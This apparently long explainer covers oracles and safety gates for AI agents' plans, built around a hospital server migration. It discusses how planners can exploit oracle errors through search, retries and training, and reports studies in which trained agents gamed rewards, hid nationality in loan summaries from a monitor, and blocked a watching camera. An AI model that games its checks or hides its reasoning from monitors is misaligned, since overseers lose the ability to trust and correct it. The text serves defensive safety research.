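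The kitchen program can fully check a plan only for the harms on its list, which include contaminated, undercooked and unwashed food and appliances left on. A plan that serves peanuts to a guest who is allergic to them could pass. The hospital could build a similar checker for its servers, where technicians know what each command does, but not for its patients.

### Putting the deletion last

One of GPT-5.4's corrected kitchen plans used almost the same actions in a safer order. In the original plan, the agent handled raw bacon and then touched the bread without washing its hands. In the corrected plan, it handled the bread and cheese first. The bacon still contaminated the agent's hands, but there was no ready-to-eat food left to touch.

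The hospital can apply the same idea to its move. Deleting the old copy is the one command that staff can't reverse, so it should come last, when the most evidence is available:

1. Freeze new bookings on the booking site.
2. Copy the records to the new server, and keep the old server running.
3. Switch the booking site to the new server and reopen it.
4. For a week, compare the two servers every night. Reception staff also confirm that each arriving patient's booking is on the new server.
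5. If the week passes without a discrepancy, submit the deletion to the gate as a separate plan, with a limit of 1 per cent instead of 5.

The earlier calculation gives the stricter limit if a harmful deletion is 99 times as bad as a successful one is good. If staff find a discrepancy, they keep the old copy and use it to repair the new one.

| Uncertainty | Original plan | Reordered plan |
|---|---|---|
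| Did the tool copy every record? | The oracle has to estimate this in advance | Staff compare the servers and can still recover missing records |
| Does the outside clinic still use the old server? | A wrong forecast loses its bookings | Any booking it makes during the week appears in the nightly comparison |
| Does a system that nobody has thought of use the old server? | The oracle gives this no probability at all | Its entries appear in the comparison too |
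| Does the new server work in daily use? | The oracle has to estimate this in advance | Staff have a week of experience with it |
| How will patients react to the freeze? | Unknown | Still unknown |

The third row matters most because neither the bounds on harm nor simulation can cover a system that nobody has thought of. A nightly comparison finds new entries on the old server no matter who made them.

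A week of confirmed bookings still leaves some doubt about whether the copy is complete. Suppose a partial copy has a 5 per cent chance of passing the nightly comparisons. All seven comparisons use the same program, so they count as one piece of evidence. Suppose also that if records are missing, there is a 10 per cent chance that none of the affected patients arrives that week. Together, the comparisons and the bookings reduce the probability that the copy is partial from about 10 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent.

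The evidence about the outside clinic is much weaker. If a clinic that still uses the server has a 10 per cent chance of making no entry in a month, it has about a 58 per cent chance of making none in a week. After a week with no entries, there is still a 1.4 per cent chance that the clinic uses the old server and would lose its next booking. The total risk is about 1.5 per cent, so the gate blocks the deletion.

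Waiting a month would reduce the risk to about 0.3 per cent, but phoning the clinic would be faster. The hospital has to find out only because the limit is stricter. The original limit of 5 per cent would have allowed the deletion after a week.

Dividing the plan also makes the oracle's task easier. Before the move, it only has to predict what happens up to the end of the week, while the old copy still exists. It predicts the effects of the deletion later, from evidence a few hours old. Predicting less far ahead matters because the predictors in the tests of language-model agents often missed more of the risky actions when they predicted further ahead.

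However, waiting has drawbacks. The hospital has to protect two sets of patient records for longer, which raises the risk of records being exposed, the other listed harm. Reception staff have more work, and a week is too short to reveal problems with yearly appointments.

Some irreversible steps can't come last. An agent that reschedules appointments has to tell the patients before they arrive, and it can't undo telling them. People may also mistake an irreversible step for a reversible one. Closing the hospital's booking site may seem reversible because the site can be reopened, but by then a patient may have given up and gone without treatment.

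### What each method needs

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumption | Cost | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled simulation | Harm is rarer than p in the simulator, with 95% confidence | The simulator resembles the real world | About 3/p clean runs | Tasks with a tested simulator |
| Learned model of the agent (ProbGuard) | The estimated risk is close to the true one, given enough recorded runs | The chosen facts capture everything relevant to the risk | Hundreds to many thousands of recorded runs | Routine tasks that an agent repeats |
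| Approval on observed facts (Active Epistemic Control) | An approved plan works, except for errors in the observations | Observations are reliable, and the verifier's rules are correct | Time to check facts, and some rejected good plans | Tasks where an agent can inspect what it needs to know |
| Closed-domain checker (SIMMER) | The plan causes no listed harm under the model's rules | The rules and the list of harms are complete | Work to write and correct the rules | Kitchens, server commands and similar systems with known rules |
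| Irreversible steps last, with a new check | Staff can still correct mistakes that they find before the last step | Problems appear during the wait, and the earlier steps are reversible | Delay, and the upkeep of a way back | Migrations, deletions and gradual changes |

The hospital can use each method for the part of the move where its assumption holds. It can test the order of the server commands with a closed-domain checker and the copying tool with sampled simulation. It can settle the question about the clinic with a phone call, and keeping the old copy protects against some of the problems everyone overlooked. The hospital still won't know how patients will react to the freeze, but it could learn something about that by freezing bookings for ten minutes on a quiet evening and counting the calls.

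## What happens when the planner searches for plans the oracle will pass?

A capable planner may consider thousands of plans and submit only the one with the lowest risk predicted by the oracle. That plan may score lowest because it is safe or because the oracle underestimates its risk. The oracle is therefore less accurate on the plans it receives than on typical plans.

### The optimizer's curse

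The hospital's planner writes ten versions of the move, and each really has a 6 per cent risk of losing appointments. The gate's limit is 5 per cent, so it should block them all. The oracle's forecasts are right on average, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the planner submits a version at random, the forecast falls below the limit about 16 times in 100. If it submits the version with the lowest forecast, that happens 82 times in 100.

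Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who always choose the option with the best estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. The averages below are their figures applied to the hospital. Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces those figures in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The figure for thirty versions comes from *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

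| Versions compared | Average of the lowest forecast | Chance that it is below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 16% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 40% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 82% |
| 30 | about 4% | 99% |

The proof compares the chosen plan with the truly safest plan. The chosen plan's forecast risk is no higher and its true risk is no lower, so the oracle understates its risk by at least as much as it understates the safest plan's. The oracle's average error for the safest plan is zero, so its average understatement of the chosen plan's risk is zero or more.

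The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.85 for three equal options. Smith and Winkler first gave the 0.54 figure as 0.22 and corrected it in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

Errors that affect all plans equally don't add to the curse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score with a constant error still ranks everything correctly. But a gate with a fixed limit depends on the scores themselves, so if the oracle understates every risk by 8 percentage points, harmful plans pass even when the planner isn't searching for them.

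Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior. If the hospital knows that versions of this move usually have a risk of about 6 per cent, also with a standard deviation of 1 point, it should correct a forecast of 4.5 per cent to about 5.2, and the gate would block the plan. Ben-Haim questions where such probabilities would come from. Records of ordinary moves contain little information about a kind of plan the planner has just invented.

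A search can also find rare plans that the oracle badly misjudges. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs and a score that mixes true quality with an irrelevant feature.

| Output | How often the system produces it | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

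When two ordinary outputs are compared, the better one usually scores higher. Outputs drawn at random have an average acceptability of 0.74, but a system that always submits the highest-scoring output submits C, which has an acceptability of 0.4. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the effect of stronger selection depends on how common extreme errors are compared with extreme quality. If extreme errors are common enough, stronger selection makes the true result worse.

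*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured the effect of selection on a small language model that wrote programs and judged them without running them. When the model wrote one program per problem, it accepted about 47 per cent of its programs, and 27 per cent passed hidden tests. When it picked its favourite of 16 programs for each problem, it accepted about 88 per cent of its picks, but only 29 per cent passed.

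Developers can cause a similar problem when they tune an oracle. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with human labels 80 per cent of the time on the small subset used for tuning, but only 51.9 per cent on the full test suite.

### A thousand attempts

A planner that receives only "yes" or "no" can't compare the oracle's forecasts, but it can keep submitting variants of a plan until one passes. If the oracle misses 1 harmful plan in 1,000, and its errors on different variants are independent, the chance that at least one of n harmful variants passes is 1 − 0.999^n. That is 1 per cent for 10 variants, 9.5 per cent for 100 and 63 per cent for 1,000.

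Real variants usually resemble each other. If the oracle misses either all of them or none, the chance that at least one of a thousand gets through is still 0.1 per cent, the same as for a single attempt. The more the variants differ in ways that affect the oracle's verdict, the closer the chance gets to 63 per cent.

A limit on retries rarely stops an honest planner. Suppose the oracle wrongly blocks 1 harmless plan in 100, again independently on each attempt. With three attempts, a harmless plan would be blocked every time in only one case in a million, while a harmful plan would have a 0.3 per cent chance of passing. The gate has to count attempts across the whole job, because several copies of the planner could otherwise each use a full allowance. The hospital also has to restrict access to the oracle, since a planner with a private copy can search for plans that pass without submitting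 any to the gate.

Earlier rejections are evidence that the plan that finally passes is harmful. If 1 plan in 10,000 is harmful, a plan that passes at the first attempt has about a 1 in 10 million chance of being harmful. If a planner's variants are either all harmful or all harmless, and the fourth passes after three rejections, the chance that it is harmful is about 9 per cent. The true increase is probably smaller, because an oracle that wrongly blocks one harmless plan tends to block similar ones too, but it is still a good reason to involve a person after a few rejections. Bengio's *Introducing LawZero* describes a predictor without memory, which would have no record of having rejected three similar plans. The gate would have to count the rejections and include the count in the question.

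The planner can also learn from the oracle's feedback. If the oracle returns a numerical score instead of a bare refusal, the planner can see whether each change brought the plan closer to the limit, which makes a search much faster. Reasons for a rejection help an honest planner repair its plan, but over many rejections they also show which problems the oracle tends to overlook. The hospital could compromise by sending the planner a short reason and showing the scores only to staff.

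### Training on the oracle's verdicts

If the oracle checks a planner's plans only during deployment, the planner can learn from a few rejections in each job. Training the planner on the oracle's verdicts gives it far more attempts and makes what it learns permanent. If a planner submits 100,000 harmful plans during training and the oracle misses 1 in 1,000, about 100 of them are rewarded. Training then reinforces whatever those plans have in common, even if the planner never tried to fool anyone.

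Zhou trained a model on school mathematics problems, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The model judged its answers without an answer key, and a separate check, not used in training, counted the correct ones. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20 per cent. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between the two shares did not grow, so training on the model's own verdicts had caused the growth.

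These conditions were unusually bad for the judge. Zhou had kept accuracy low by stopping the model from writing out its reasoning, which left room for a large gap, because the gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. When models could write out their reasoning and got 76 to 88 per cent right, the gap was only 9 to 13 percentage points. With a model from another family, the judge's acceptance rate rose significantly in three of five runs.

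Training against an imperfect score can help at first. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which a fixed model stood in for human annotators. As training against a learned score moved the system further from its starting point, the true reward rose and then fell. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) finds that some errors in the score hardly matter, depending on the system's initial behaviour and how it learns. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The danger is that training raises the score by increasing the bias while quality stays flat or falls.

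An oracle's average accuracy is a poor guide to which errors a planner will exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained small models against several judges and could predict which flaw a model would exploit first by multiplying how often the model already produced the relevant pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. In one comparison, the model exploited the judge with an accuracy of 0.979 in all three runs, but the judge with an accuracy of 0.933 in only one. The hospital should therefore test its oracle on plans from the planner it will use.

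An oracle's errors about a whole kind of plan are likely to spread further than its isolated errors. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model mostly memorised it for that question alone. But when one strict judge rejected eleven of twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states, the model went on to refuse 98 per cent of the new questions of this kind that it could previously answer. The loss did not show in its accuracy or its overall refusal rate. An oracle that wrongly blocks a few night-time server moves could similarly teach a planner to stop proposing any.

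### Rewarding one step at a time

Training on verdicts is most dangerous when an early action can make a later check easier to pass. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove that incentive. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest

reward now + expected later rewards.

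MONA replaces the second term with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be:

reward now + overseer's approval.

The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. If the hospital's planner chose a weak record count so that its copy would later pass, ordinary training would reward the choice once the copy passed. Under MONA, the choice would earn approval only if the overseer thought the count was good.

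Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three test environments. The first two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the third was a simple grid.

| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote correct but very simple tests, then programs that passed them and did badly on hidden tests | Had a lower measured reward but did better on the hidden tests |
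| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hid the nationality in the tone of the summary | Decided without using nationality |
| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Blocked the camera with one box and pushed both in for extra reward | Pushed in one box |

In the loan task, the researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. A monitor penalised any mention of it, and both agents received almost no penalties. The monitor missed that the first agent's decisions depended on nationality, which the researchers found only by changing the nationality in otherwise identical applications. The penalty may not have caused the hiding, however, because the agent still hid its use of nationality when they accidentally rewarded mentions of it instead. Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless compare training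 against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, which select for resistant bacteria.

When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened after a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision, the agent again hid nationality in its summaries. They warn that a powerful predictor could cause the same problem without observing any outcomes. If it noticed the hidden nationality, it could correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why the forecast was high. An oracle that supplies approval should therefore forecast whether patients will keep their appointments, not whether the move will pass the hospital's checks.

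MONA doesn't prevent an agent from cheating within a single step, so it offers little protection if the planner submits the whole move as one plan, which counts as one step. It suits a gate that checks actions one at a time. MONA also rules out good strategies that the overseer can't appreciate in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which looked like a blunder when the Go program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol in 2016. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think more monitoring is the better first response.

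### When planner and oracle share blind spots

If the planner and the oracle come from the same base model, they will often accept the same plans. In Zhou's mathematics experiment, the model accepted 65 per cent of its own wrong answers before training and 91 per cent afterwards. Two judges from other model families took no part in the training. The Gemma model accepted 92 per cent of the trained model's wrong answers, and the Llama model accepted 57 per cent.

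Requiring several judges to agree helped less than one might hope. A panel of judges from all three families, which accepted an answer only if every judge did, still passed 55 per cent of the wrong answers. Even if the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have passed about 47 per cent, because two of the judges accepted almost everything. Training against such a panel raised the share of wrong answers it accepted to 73 per cent, and raised the share accepted by a larger judge not used in the training from 56 to 85 per cent.

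Yue and Vance found that judges also tend to reject the same correct answers. When one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three usually did too. A majority vote of five judges caused about the same loss of former capitals as a single strict judge.

Changing the order of the judge's work made a much bigger difference. When Zhou told the judge to recompute the answer and reject it if uncertain, it still accepted 72 per cent of wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted 1.2 per cent, even though it could see the answer it was checking the whole time.

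The hospital's oracle can't write down the correct forecast before it has read the plan, but it could list every system that writes to the old server before it reads the planner's plan or explanation. Zhou leaves extending the method to open-ended answers for future work, so nobody has shown that this would help as much with plans.

### How capable must the oracle be?

Bengio says that a safeguard must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors (Campus Technology, *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*, 2025). A planner that understands the server better than the oracle does could find a plan whose harm the oracle cannot predict.

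Zhou's results support this view, but mainly for judges that work out their own answers. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so it can't accept wrong answers more often than it gets those problems wrong itself. In the programming test, a judge with 8 billion parameters did better when it wrote its own solution first, but one with 1.7 billion, whose solutions were mostly wrong, did slightly worse. Size alone helped much less. A judge with 14 billion parameters that only assessed the answers it received still accepted 77 per cent of the wrong mathematics answers from a trained model less than a third of its size.

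A less capable oracle can still be useful if it blocks plans it doesn't understand, but a planner could search for harmful plans that look familiar to the oracle.

### Plans chosen for their summaries

People may still have to judge a plan, for example when the gate refers it to staff. The plan may be thousands of commands long, so they rely on a summary of what it would do. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools versus agents* that producing good summaries is then nearly the whole problem. If an AI ranks plans by whether people will later agree that the summary was good, a plan that kills everyone or alters their minds could rank first with the summary "cure all humans". An objective definition of a good summary has a similar weakness, because the search would sacrifice anything the definition left out.

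People can't easily train a better summariser by choosing among its summaries, since they don't know what the plans would actually do. They could train it on simple plans, but Armstrong doubts that this training would carry over to plans that change the world. He considers the remaining option, spot checks, better than nothing but weak.

Some commenters replied that he was assuming an opaque system, and that simpler AIs could help people monitor more complex ones. Another argued, much as Karnofsky had, that a tool only reports which plans score best. That answers the worry about deliberate deception, but a search can select misleading summaries without any intent to deceive. Suppose the planner has 200 plans, each with one serious flaw, and an honest summariser mentions a flaw 95 per cent of the time. About ten summaries will omit the flaw, and if the planner chooses the plan whose summary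 reads best, it will probably submit one of those ten.

The hospital can reduce this effect by having the planner choose its plan before anyone writes a summary. Staff could also ask a second system to describe a few randomly chosen steps in detail.

### Searching less and keeping the oracle separate

One reply to all these problems is to limit the search. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of ordinary plans instead of always taking the top one. If it picks from the top half, no plan becomes more than twice as likely as it would be in a random choice among all ordinary plans. For the three outputs above, it would choose C 4 per cent of the time and A otherwise, for an average acceptability of 0.88. A random choice would average 0.74, and always taking the top-scoring output would give 0.4.

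The fraction has to suit the task. A quantilizer that picked from the top 2 per cent would always choose C. If 1 ordinary plan in 1,000 is harmful, picking from the top 1 per cent could raise the risk to up to 1 in 10. The method therefore works best for tasks where most ordinary plans are safe and a fairly good plan is enough, such as the hospital's move.

Using several oracles helps if they draw on different evidence. A program that counts records and a receptionist who phones the clinic are unlikely to make the same mistake, whereas Zhou's three language models often made the same mistakes. The cautious bounds on harm also help, because they apply to every possible action at once. A planner can't get around them by searching while their assumptions hold, but it could still exploit the errors of a network that only approximates them.

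Under consequence invariance, the oracle is never rewarded for the planner's success, but the planner can still find the oracle's honest mistakes. To make that harder, developers would also have to keep the oracle's verdicts out of the planner's training. If the planner is rewarded for each completed move and the oracle's gate is active during training, a blocked plan gets no reward, so the verdicts shape what the planner learns even if the reward formula leaves them out. The developers would have to train the planner in a sandbox without the gate.
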